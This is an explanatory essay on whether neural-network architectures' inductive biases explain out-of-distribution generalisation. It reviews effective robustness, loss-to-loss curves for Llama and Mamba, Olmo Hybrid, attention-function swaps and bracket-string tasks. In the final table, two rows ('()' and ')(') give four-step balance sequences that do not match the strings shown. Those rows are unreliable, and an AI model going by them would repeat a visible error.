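# Do architectures' inductive biases explain how neural networks generalise beyond their training distribution?

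## What inductive bias means and how it differs from a uniform accuracy gap

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the known answers in a set of examples. The architecture is the set of operations the network applies and the connections between them, which stay fixed during training.

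New inputs to a trained network are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training examples. Inputs from a different source, such as tissue slides from another hospital or strings longer than any in training, are out-of-distribution (OOD), and researchers call the change of source a distribution shift. Accuracy usually drops under a shift, often by different amounts for different architectures.

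The uniform-gap explanation is that some architectures are simply better learners. A network that is more accurate on familiar data would then also be more accurate on unfamiliar data, by a predictable amount. The distinct-bias explanation, which uses "bias" in a technical sense, is that each architecture steers training towards its own kind of solution. The same tendency would then make a network perform well under one shift in the data and badly under another.

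### Why every learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980. As Gordon and desJardins quote it, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. The word does not imply error or unfairness here.

A small example shows why a learner needs an inductive bias. A task with three yes/no inputs and a yes/no answer has 8 possible inputs and 2^8 = 256 possible rules. If the learner is given the correct answers for six of the inputs, four rules still fit, one for each combination of answers on the other two. For either unseen input, two of these rules answer yes and two answer no, so the data don't favour either answer. The same is true of larger tasks. With n yes/no inputs and m distinct examples, 2^(2^n − m) rules still fit, and exactly half of them answer yes on any given unseen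 input. A learner that treats all the remaining rules alike can only guess. To do better, it has to favour some rules before it sees the data, and that preference has to suit the world. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that a mismatched bias does harm.

For neural networks it is convenient to treat the preference as a prior, a weighting over functions that exists before any training. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, use the term this way. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a bound that shows what the prior buys:

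R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

Here h is the solution the learner chooses, R̂(h) is its average error on n training examples, and R(h) is its expected error on new ones. P(h) is the prior weight of h, Δ is the range of the error measure, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With n = 10,000, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a solution with prior weight 2^−100 can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new examples than on the training set. For a solution with weight 2^−10,000, the limit is about 59 points, which guarantees very little. The bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so two architectures can both satisfy it comfortably and still perform differently on out-of-distribution data.

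Wilson also distinguishes restriction biases, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which only rank them. Fitting only straight lines is a restriction bias. Fitting a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term is a soft bias, because the polynomial stays straight when a line fits the data but bends when a line doesn't. An architecture can have either kind of bias.

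Architecture is only one source of inductive bias. Battaglia and colleagues also list weight decay, data augmentation, the order of training examples and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) say that the architecture determines a class of functions and the optimiser selects one function within it. They leave architecture out of their experiments because comparing architectures in a controlled way is "delicate".

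### What a network can represent, what training finds, and what it scores

People often confuse these three. The usual example for distinguishing them is parity, the task of reporting whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can represent parity, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) recount that training does not find that setting, and they offer an explanation based on sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. For parity every flip changes it, so every string of length N has sensitivity N. Kövér and colleagues proved, for an idealised transformer, that random starting weights almost surely give a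 function with many low-sensitivity strings once the strings are long enough. The weight settings that encode parity fill a region of zero volume. The theorem concerns weights before training, but in their experiments the tendency towards low sensitivity persisted afterwards. Transformers do learn majority, the task of reporting whether a string has more ones than zeros, for which most strings have sensitivity zero.

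*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) calls this a "disconnect between expressive capacity and learnability", and it undermines arguments that transformers will learn a task because they can represent it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked seven formal theories of which tasks transformers find easy or hard against trained networks. Predictions of "hard" held up much better than predictions of "easy", which tend to rest on hand-built weights that training may not reach. A correct prediction of "hard" can still give the wrong reason. On parity, the transformers failed to fit even their training data, which points to an optimisation problem rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

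A test score is the accuracy of one trained network on one test set, and two networks with the same score may have learned different rules. Inductive bias concerns which solutions training tends to find, so a test can reveal it only on inputs where the candidate solutions give different outputs.

### The architectures

The simplest building block is the fully connected layer, in which every input number can influence every output number. Two such layers compute W′φ(Wx + b) + b′, where x is the input, the W's and b's are weights, and φ is a fixed non-linear function applied to each number separately. Without φ, the two layers would reduce to a single linear map. Battaglia and colleagues rate this design's inductive bias as very weak. Most other architectures differ from it by removing connections or reusing weights.

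A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, does both. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input, and the same small filter w slides over every position:

y_i = φ(Σ_k w_k x_{i+k} + b)

For a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, a fully connected layer with as many outputs as inputs needs 1,048,576 weights, not counting the constant added to each output, while a 3 × 3 convolutional filter needs only nine because it reuses them at every position. The resulting biases are locality (nearby pixels belong together) and translation (a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears). Wilson reports that trained vision transformers, which don't have the translation constraint, can preserve translation symmetry more closely than convolutional networks, because sampling artefacts inside convolutional networks break it. An architecture's design therefore lets us predict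 a network's bias, but we still have to test the prediction on the trained network.

An autoencoder with a bottleneck learns to reproduce its input from a shorter code. An encoder f maps the input x to the code z = f(x), a decoder g maps the code back to x̂ = g(z), and training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. If x has 100 numbers and z has three, the network can reproduce x only where three numbers are enough to reconstruct all 100, so it must discard the variation that helps least in reconstructing x. Other networks can have bottleneck layers too.

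Recurrent networks (RNNs) read a sequence one item at a time and keep what they have read in a state h of fixed size:

h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

The weights W and U are the same at every step, so an update that works at step 5 is available at step 500. Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent design with a protected memory c, updated by c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The network computes the gates f_t and i_t, with values between 0 and 1, from the current item and the previous state. The gate f_t sets how much old memory to keep, and i_t sets how much of the new candidate c̃_t to write.

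State-space models (SSMs) drop the non-linearity from the state update:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

Substituting the equation into itself, from an empty starting state, gives h_t = B x_t + A B x_{t−1} + A² B x_{t−2} + …, so an item k steps back affects the current state through Aᵏ. The main practical attraction of linearity is that a computer can work out all the steps in parallel. With a fixed A, the state is just a weighted sum of the inputs. Mamba, the best-known model of the family, lets the update depend on the current item. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, use a version that goes further, h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t−1}, with a full matrix for each possible input. This version computes parity correctly at any length if the state is (1, 0) for even and (0, 1) for odd, the matrix for input 0 changes nothing, and the matrix for input 1 swaps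 the two entries.

A transformer has no running state of fixed size. For each position i it computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, all linear functions of the current representation of that item. Attention then compares the query with every key in view and averages the values accordingly:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m), and the output at i is Σ_j a_ij v_j

A fully connected layer follows, and the network stacks several such blocks. Because a weighted average does not depend on the order of the items, designers usually add a positional encoding, numbers that mark each item's position. The number of blocks is fixed, so a longer input adds items to compare but no processing steps.

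Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a transformer can work out the current state of affairs afresh from the whole context at each position. A recurrent network receives only its previous state and the current item, so it has to update its state with each item as it arrives or lose that information. They call the resulting preference for repeatable single-step updates an "induction bias", after the induction step in a proof.

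### The two explanations as rival predictions

The uniform-gap explanation fits in one equation. For a given shift,

OOD accuracy = f(in-distribution accuracy)

where f is the same for every architecture. Each shift may have its own f, and some shifts are harsher than others. But anyone who knows a network's in-distribution accuracy and the shift can predict its OOD accuracy without asking how the network is built. The view grew out of image classification, where Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found many architectures close to a shared line. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found something similar for the losses of language models, and asked whether current architectures have distinct biases at all.

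The line relating accuracy in distribution to accuracy under the shift is straight only after a change of scale. A common choice is the logit, log(x / (1 − x)), which stretches out the region near 0% and 100%. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives the fitted baseline β as logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where x is accuracy in distribution. With made-up values of w = 1 and b = −0.8, a network at 90% in distribution should score about 80% under the shift, and a network at 70% should score about 51%. The first loses about 10 points and the second about 19, but both sit on the curve, so the larger drop is not evidence of a different bias.

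Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced the measure that takes the curve into account. They call it effective robustness:

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from the shared curve. The motivating example compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% under distribution shift with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but it also started 10 points higher, so ranking the two on the shifted test alone would mix up robustness with in-distribution accuracy.

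Under the uniform-gap explanation, ρ stays near zero for every architecture on every shift, apart from noise. Under the distinct-bias explanation, ρ departs from zero, and its sign depends on the shift. An architecture lands above the curve where the new data suit the solutions it prefers and below it where they don't. The sign should also be predictable from the architecture's design, ideally before anyone runs the test, since otherwise any scatter would count as support. An architecture that sat above the curve on every shift would fit neither explanation well. It would refute the shared curve, but it would look like general robustness rather than a preference that helps on some shifts and hurts on others.

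Taori and colleagues noted that the baseline might depend on architecture for shifts outside their collection. The baseline is also hard to use on synthetic tasks, because networks often reach 100% accuracy in distribution, where the logit is infinite and a fitted line can't predict OOD accuracy. Experimenters on such tasks directly compare the OOD scores of networks that tie in distribution.

### An invented example

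Networks A and B have different architectures. The figures are invented.

| | In distribution | First shift | Second shift | Mean of the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Network B | 90% | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |

No single function f fits both networks on the first shift, because f(90%) would have to be 80% for A and 60% for B. The same problem arises on the second shift, where B is more accurate than A. Suppose that a baseline from many other networks gives 70% on the first shift and 65% on the second for a network with 90% accuracy in distribution. Then A's effective robustness is +10 points on the first shift and −10 on the second, while B's is −10 and +10. Both networks have the same mean accuracy over the two shifts, so a benchmark that reported only averages would give them the same score.

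With 1,000 items per test, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 2 points on either shift, so chance in the choice of test items cannot explain gaps of 20 points. The table therefore rules out a shared curve, at least for these two networks. It doesn't show that architecture causes the difference, because A and B are two training runs, which can differ in many other ways.

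### What a controlled comparison must hold equal

Seven rival causes come up again and again.

- Training data. If A learned from more varied examples, its success on the first shift may be due to them. Taori and colleagues found that more diverse training data was the only intervention that improved robustness on several natural shifts. Equal quantity is not enough: according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing only the size of the training set, with its distribution held constant, leaves effective robustness where it was. And if A and B trained on different sources, "in distribution" means a different test set for each.
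- Parameter count. A network with more weights can represent more functions and memorise more examples.
- Compute, meaning the amount of calculation in training and use. Matching it can rule out matching the parameters. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, compared one transformer block applied repeatedly with a stack of seven separate blocks, because those two cost about the same to run. The stack has seven times as many block weights.
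- Tuning. A learning rate (the size of each weight update) that suits a transformer may cripple an LSTM. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave every architecture the same grid of three learning rates and five random seeds, and counted a task as learned if any of the 15 runs succeeded. That is fair between architectures, though it measures what training can find with some luck and not what it usually finds.
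- Random seed, which fixes the starting weights and often the order of the examples. On Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues saw models at 95% in distribution range from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Much of the spread survived averaging each model over ten runs, but with one run apiece nobody could have known that. A search over many variants has the opposite problem, since some variant will look good by chance. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, met it by running their standard networks on a large number of seeds as well, so that both sides had similar chances of a lucky outlier.
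- Input encoding. Jung and colleagues kept the recurrent network fixed and added a standard positional encoding, and accuracy on sequences somewhat longer than those in training fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks need different positional encodings. Whether the encoding belongs to the architecture is partly a matter of definition, but a comparison that changes both at once cannot say which one mattered.
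- Objective, the answers that training rewards. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers need fewer examples when the intermediate results come after the whole input, and recurrent networks when each result sits beside the item it belongs to. A comparison in only one of these formats would favour one side.

No experiment holds all seven factors perfectly equal, and experiments often cannot match even parameters and compute at the same time. The useful question about a result is therefore which of the seven could have produced the observed pattern, including its direction.

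### Kinds of test

An experimenter can choose training data that fits two different rules equally well. *Patterning* (2026) describes a network trained to classify strings of parentheses as correctly formed or not. The training set leaves out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested, such as "))((". Every remaining string satisfies both rules (equal counts and proper nesting) or neither, so a network can reach a perfect training score with either one. Testing it on the omitted strings then shows which rule it learned. Of all the designs, this is the closest to Mitchell's definition, because both rules are consistent with the training data and something else must determine which one the network learns.

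Tests on longer sequences measure how accuracy falls as inputs grow beyond the lengths used in training. They suit questions about recurrence, since a reusable update should keep working on longer inputs. But they change more than one thing at a time, because a longer input requires more steps and contains positions that were absent from training. Other tests hold out whole systems. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained networks to predict the motion of some dynamical systems and tested them on others whose equations were not used in training. Masking tests hide or remove part of the input and measure how the predictions change, which gives evidence about what a trained network relies on.

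The most direct way to isolate the effect of architecture is to change one component and keep the rest fixed. *Data-Driven Learnability Transition of Measurement-Induced Entanglement* (2025) does this with networks trained to reconstruct a quantum state from a record of measurements. It compares a transformer, a bidirectional LSTM and a plain fully connected network, all with the same output layer, loss and optimiser. The transformer had the lowest error throughout, but all three began to fail at essentially the same circuit depth. This shows that networks with very different biases can fail at the same level of difficulty, though it provides little evidence about out-of-distribution accuracy because the experiment varied the difficulty of the task and not the source of the data.

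Teney and colleagues tested a much smaller swap on algorithmic tasks. They replaced only the non-linear functions inside a transformer with curves tuned to one task, froze the curves, and retrained the weights from scratch. Learning on some tasks, such as four-digit addition, became two to three times faster. Most of the gains did not carry over to other tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer. The distinct-bias explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is mostly about learning new tasks, not OOD accuracy on one task. In the one length test, on copying a string, the tuned design stayed accurate on longer strings than the version it started from. However, the curves were tuned on lengths up to 15 and the weights were trained only on lengths up to 10, so the tuning had already covered some of the longer strings. The result shows that a small change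 in architecture can carry a bias towards length generalisation, but leaves open whether an architecture would have that bias without being tuned for it.

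## Transformers and Mamba trained on the same text

The best evidence for the uniform-gap explanation now comes from language models, but the idea began with image benchmarks. Researchers had rebuilt the test sets of several well-known ones, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracies on the new sets differed substantially from those on the old sets, but a model's old score predicted its new one almost exactly. In 2020 Taori and colleagues used this relationship as the baseline for effective robustness.

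Miller and colleagues then tested how widely the regularity held, using more than 3,000 trained models. They rescaled accuracies with the probit, a close relative of the logit. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a rebuilt test set. For 162 models trained on satellite images, it accounted for 98.4% on images from later years. The CIFAR-10 models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by looking up the most similar training pictures, and these fell on the same line as deep convolutional networks. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of examples only moved it along the same line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep networks have very little in common, so this was a serious problem for the view that design shapes behaviour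 under shift.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions besides the tumour images of Camelyon17. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures weakened the correlation. On wildlife photographs from new camera sites, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, followed one line, while networks trained from scratch followed another, which accounted for only 54% of their variation. Later work, such as the 2022 study of the image model CLIP, mostly added evidence for the role of data. Also in 2022, Awadalla and colleagues found that three types of fine-tuned language model shared one trend on reading-comprehension tasks.

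### One curve for Llama and Mamba

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the equivalent test on language models, using loss in place of accuracy. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Their proposed relation between a model's losses on two datasets x and y is a shifted power law:

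L_y = K (L_x − E_x)^c + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses of the same model on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are floors, the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach on x and y at any size. The bracket is the part of the loss on x that better training could still remove. A model one unit above its floor on x is K units above its floor on y. Because c is the exponent, halving the distance to the floor on x multiplies the distance to the floor on y by 2^−c.

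Suppose, with made-up values, that E_x = 2, E_y = 3, K = 1.5 and c = 0.8. A model with a loss of 3 on x should then have a loss of 4.5 on y, and a model with a loss of 2.5 on x should have a loss of about 3.86 on y. If two architectures share all four constants, the loss on x is enough to predict the loss on y for either of them. This relation is the function f of the uniform-gap explanation, written for losses.

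To see which choices change the constants, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a 417-million-parameter Llama-3 (a transformer) and a 420-million-parameter Mamba. They used three corpora: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (a cleaned crawl of the web) and a copyright-free version of The Pile (a mixture of many sources). With published models from other groups, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and they fitted each curve to 200 to 800 of them. They tested the models on five text corpora and nine question-answering tasks. For the tasks, they measured loss only on the correct answer. They then changed one factor at a time, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

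Changing the training corpus shifted the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or replacing Llama with Mamba had a minor effect. Changing the model size, context length, learning rate, learning-rate schedule or weight decay had almost no effect.

The numbers are clearest for pairs of models that were each trained on about 8 billion tokens. Each cell gives Mamba's loss first, then Llama's. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

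| Training corpus | Same corpus, held-out text | The Pile | ARC-Easy | Mean of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 / 2.90 | 4.02 / 3.89 | 5.27 / 5.73 | 3.88 / 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 / 2.75 | 2.75 / 2.75 | 6.07 / 5.96 | 4.70 / 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 / 3.17 | 4.13 / 4.05 | 6.34 / 6.25 | 4.75 / 4.78 |

In distribution, Mamba and Llama match to two decimal places in every row. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raises the mean task loss by 0.87 for Mamba and 0.74 for Llama, while swapping the architecture changes it by at most 0.16.

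Results on individual test sets are less consistent. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba is 0.13 worse than Llama on The Pile and 0.46 better on ARC-Easy. A slightly smaller pair, of 368 and 365 million parameters, differs in the same directions, by 0.17 and 0.36. Most of the ARC-Easy pattern may be noise or an interaction with the corpus, because Llama does better there after training on C4, and after training on The Pile, which model does better depends on model size. But Mamba's deficit on The Pile, though small, appears in all four pairs trained on other corpora, which is consistent with a distinct inductive bias.

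### What a shared curve leaves open

Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures "might encode very similar inductive biases". They go further in their discussion, saying it is hard to argue that other architectures would meaningfully change the curves, since Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the dominant designs. This seems too strong, because Llama and GPT are both transformers, so the set holds only two families. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found a group of published Llama models off the curve, and suggest this may be because those models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them (weight tying). If they are right, a fairly minor change in architecture moved the curve more than replacing attention altogether did.

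Average loss can hide opposite differences between two models. Suppose a transformer and a recurrent network are tested on a text in which 20% of the tokens repeat an earlier phrase. The recurrent network's loss is 0.16 higher on the repeated tokens and 0.04 lower on the rest, so the two models have the same average loss, because 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.8 × 0.04. On a legal contract with 60% repetition, the recurrent network would be 0.08 worse, and on a text with 5% repetition it would be 0.03 better. The averages would match on any test set with the same share of repetition as the first text, and most large web corpora are probably alike in this respect. The main plots of Mayilvahanan and colleagues also average across test sets, which can hide opposite differences between those sets.

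A shared curve also doesn't show how quickly each architecture learns, because it relates one loss to another without regard to how many tokens a model was trained on. One architecture could need half as many tokens as another to reach the same losses, and the curve would be the same.

Finally, the test covers a limited range of conditions. The models trained for the test were small and read at most about 8 billion tokens, with contexts of 1,024 to 3,076 tokens. The nine tasks are general-purpose benchmarks that were not designed to separate attention from recurrence.

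### Olmo Hybrid: a difference in speed

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested the question of speed on a much larger scale. Olmo 3 is an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters, from the Allen Institute for AI. In three quarters of its layers, attention reaches back only over a limited window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with a linear recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Each Gated DeltaNet unit stores a matrix S and updates it at every token:

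S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

The keys k and values v play the same roles as in attention, and the unit reads its memory by multiplying S_t by a query. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, scales down the old memory. The number β_t, also between 0 and 1, controls how the content stored under the key k_t changes. A β_t of one half erases that content, and a β_t near 1 reverses its sign. The last term writes the new value under that key.

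Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. The comparison is close but not exact, because the hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters against 6.8 billion, a different learning-rate schedule, and an improved data mix that the team had prepared for a larger model. Given how much the data mattered in the Llama and Mamba experiments, the new mix may account for some of the gain, although the team saw similar trends early in training with the older mix.

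For this reason the smaller, fully matched runs matter more to the question of cause. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and pure Gated DeltaNet models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, all on the same data with the same optimiser settings. They fitted the standard formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

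With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the hybrid's B was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. The other coefficients did not clearly differ. Because D is raised only to the power 0.22, a 12% smaller B means the hybrid needs about 43% fewer tokens to bring the last term down to any given value. Its slightly higher fitted floor E offsets some of this saving. The projected saving for a 7-billion-parameter model is a factor of 1.68, with a wide interval from 0.91 to 3.47. The small runs are good evidence that architecture affects learning speed, but the large run is better evidence than they are that the effect survives at scale.

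None of this contradicts a shared loss-to-loss curve, since a model that learns faster can still be on the same curve. The benchmark scores are more direct evidence about whether the curve is shared, and they are mixed. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) and multiple-choice science and technology questions (67.4 to 64.0), but behind on code (17.1 to 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 to 68.5) despite its lower overall loss. A further stage of training on selected data put it ahead in all of these categories. Part of that recovery might come from the training recipe, because the hybrid used more heavily filtered data and a larger batch size in this stage.

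The models' ranking also reversed with input length on RULER, a long-context test. With the same method for adapting both models to long inputs, Olmo 3 scored higher at 4,000 tokens (95.8 to 92.8) and Olmo Hybrid scored higher at 64,000 (76.9 to 70.9). Both models had extra training on long documents, so these scores don't cleanly measure generalisation to unseen lengths.

To explain why a recurrent layer would help with exam questions, Merrill and colleagues extend a theory in which next-token prediction consists of a huge number of separate tasks, from common to very rare. Under this theory, a model needs fewer examples to learn a task that its architecture can express, so an architecture that can express more of the tasks reaches any given loss sooner. The theory is speculative, but it shows how both explanations could be partly true, because two architectures could have smooth and similar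 loss curves while learning different tasks.

One of the paper's experiments fits poorly with its theory of why hybrids learn faster. Without the factor of 2 in the update, the layer can erase a stored value but cannot reverse it. Small hybrids without the factor reached only 36% accuracy on a state-tracking task that hybrids with it solved perfectly. The theory predicts that they should also be worse at language modelling. But at 1 billion parameters, on a suite of mathematics, code and question-answering items, the version without the factor had a loss of 0.667 bits per byte of text, slightly better than the 0.669 of the version with it. Two designs can therefore have nearly the same average loss even when only one of them can do a particular task.

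### Which tokens differ

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the losses of Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid token by token rather than on average. They gave both models the same text and, at every token, subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's. A positive gap means that the hybrid gave the actual next token a higher probability. The texts were English prose, Python code, and HTML and LaTeX markup.

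The hybrid did better on most kinds of token, by varying amounts. For content words in prose, such as nouns, main verbs and adjectives, the average gap was 0.0384 nats (units of natural logarithm), which corresponds to a probability about 3.9% higher. For function words such as "the" and "of", it was 0.0238 nats, or about 2.4%. The difference between content and function words remained in a regression that controlled for each token's difficulty, frequency and position, and for whether it repeated something earlier. The hybrid's advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing brackets in prose, code and markup. It had almost no advantage on tokens that completed a long phrase already present in the text.

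Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of what is going on in a document, while attention is enough for a token that it can copy or match from earlier text. This fits the pattern, but two other factors could contribute. The first is that the two 7-billion-parameter models had different data mixes, and data alone might favour some content words. The second is the number of available choices. Li and Merrill prove that if a model has already narrowed the next token to a class with m members, better use of the context can lower its expected loss by at most log m. This limit is 0.69 nats for a choice between two closing brackets and 9.2 nats for a choice among 10,000 nouns. Function words belong to small classes, so they leave less room for any architecture to show an advantage, whatever computation they require.

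They also built short artificial texts to control what the model had to do. The hybrid was better at choosing a pronoun for a person introduced earlier, and at recalling which of two people had a certain attribute. The transformer was better at closing a bracket or tag, at every distance tested from 32 to 1,024 tokens. Since all of these tasks depend on something far back in the text, distance alone can't explain which model does better.

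The most informative comparison is between three smaller models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on a matched data mix: a transformer, a hybrid, and a recurrent model with no attention. The transformer and the recurrent model had roughly the same average loss, particularly late in training, so they would look alike on a plot like that of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. But the recurrent model was better on content-type words that did not complete a repeated phrase, and worse by 0.10 to 0.20 nats on tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five. Its weakness on repeated sequences is expected, because a fixed-size state can't hold everything a text may later repeat.

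So the cancellation in the invented example does happen in trained models. However, Li and Merrill chose the content-type categories because the larger hybrid had done well on them. That choice favours the hybrid in any later comparison, and perhaps the recurrent model too, though it can't explain the recurrent model's deficit on repeated text. The study shows that equal averages can hide opposite strengths, so a shift towards more repetitive text should separate the two models. Li and Merrill did not test such a shift, and the texts they used were of familiar kinds.

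### Changing only the attention function

Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, did test distribution shifts, with a much smaller change to the architecture. Standard attention uses the softmax function, which makes the weights on earlier tokens add up to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. They compared it with the sigmoid function, which gives each earlier token its own weight between 0 and 1, regardless of the rest. Their model was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, whose layers each run 12 attention units, or heads, in parallel, and they trained versions with 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 sigmoid heads per layer. The swap adds no parameters. Within each of five random seeds, all the versions had the same starting weights, order of training data and settings, so the comparison is unusually closely controlled.

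They trained on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, and tested on 15 other collections without further training. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The same difference in loss produces a larger gap in perplexity on harder text, so the last column below gives the difference between the two pure versions in loss. A minus sign means the sigmoid version did better.

| Text | All softmax | Half and half | All sigmoid | Difference in loss |
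|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (in distribution) | 21.26 | 21.37 | 21.79 | +0.02 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 140.10 | 152.92 | +0.13 |
| Film-review snippets | 82.82 | 83.72 | 88.93 | +0.07 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.75 | 24.81 | +0.01 |
| Python code | 14.40 | 13.77 | 11.67 | −0.21 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 60.51 | 47.24 | −0.31 |
| Scientific preprints | 104.98 | 99.50 | 76.86 | −0.31 |

The choice of architecture hardly affects loss in distribution. On scientific preprints, the gap in loss is nearly 13 times as large and in the opposite direction. A shared curve relating loss in distribution to loss under shift could explain the result on tweets if the curve were steep enough there. It can't explain the preprint result, because a model with slightly higher loss in distribution should not have much lower loss under shift. Seed variation is not a plausible explanation either, since the two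 pure versions' preprint scores varied by only 2 to 3 points across seeds, while the gap between them was 28 points. Some other differences are less certain, such as the one on legal bills, which is about as large as the variation between seeds.

Which model does better therefore depends on the shift, as the distinct-bias explanation requires. There is weaker evidence that the models' designs predict which will do better. Kang and colleagues found that ordering the collections from short informal text to long technical text captured 78.3% of the variation in how the five versions compared. They argue that softmax suits texts in which a few words matter, and sigmoid suits texts in which relevance is spread over many positions. But they identified the ordering from the scores and explained it afterwards. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, the pure softmax version came last on a set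 of short, informal conversations. A fair test would use this rule to rank new collections before scoring any model on them.

Replacing one function inside attention mattered more than replacing Llama with Mamba, most likely because of the choice of test text. Several of the corpora that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used for validation are filtered web pages, much like the training data. Among the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba trailed Llama by only 0.03 and 0.06 on two of these corpora, but by 0.13 on The Pile, the hardest corpus for both models. Model size could be another reason, since Kang and colleagues trained only small models on one corpus, and larger ones might differ less. Scoring the existing Llama and Mamba checkpoints on the same 15 collections would help separate these explanations without training new models.

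## Training data that fits two rules: LSTMs and transformers on bracket strings

In the bracket task in *Patterning*, the experimenter chooses two rules in advance that both fit the training data, and can test which one the network learned by using strings where the rules disagree. With ordinary text, we can't tell which rule a language model has learned, because nobody can list the rules that fit the text.

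Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used the same kind of task and trained enough networks to measure how often each rule appears.

### Two rules that agree on every training string

A network reads a string of brackets and labels it true or false. The balance at any point in the string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. The EQUAL-COUNT rule labels a string true if the balance ends at zero. The NESTED rule also requires that the balance never drop below zero, so that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket.

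| String | Balance after each bracket | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training |
|() | 1, 0, 1, 0 | true | true | training |
| ((() | 1, 2, 3, 2 | false | false | training |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | OOD test |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | true | false | OOD test |

Of the 16 bracket strings of length four, two satisfy both rules, four satisfy only EQUAL-COUNT, none satisfy only NESTED, and ten satisfy neither. The number of strings on which the rules disagree grows quickly with length. At length 20, 184,756 strings satisfy EQUAL-COUNT, but only 16,796 of those also satisfy NESTED.

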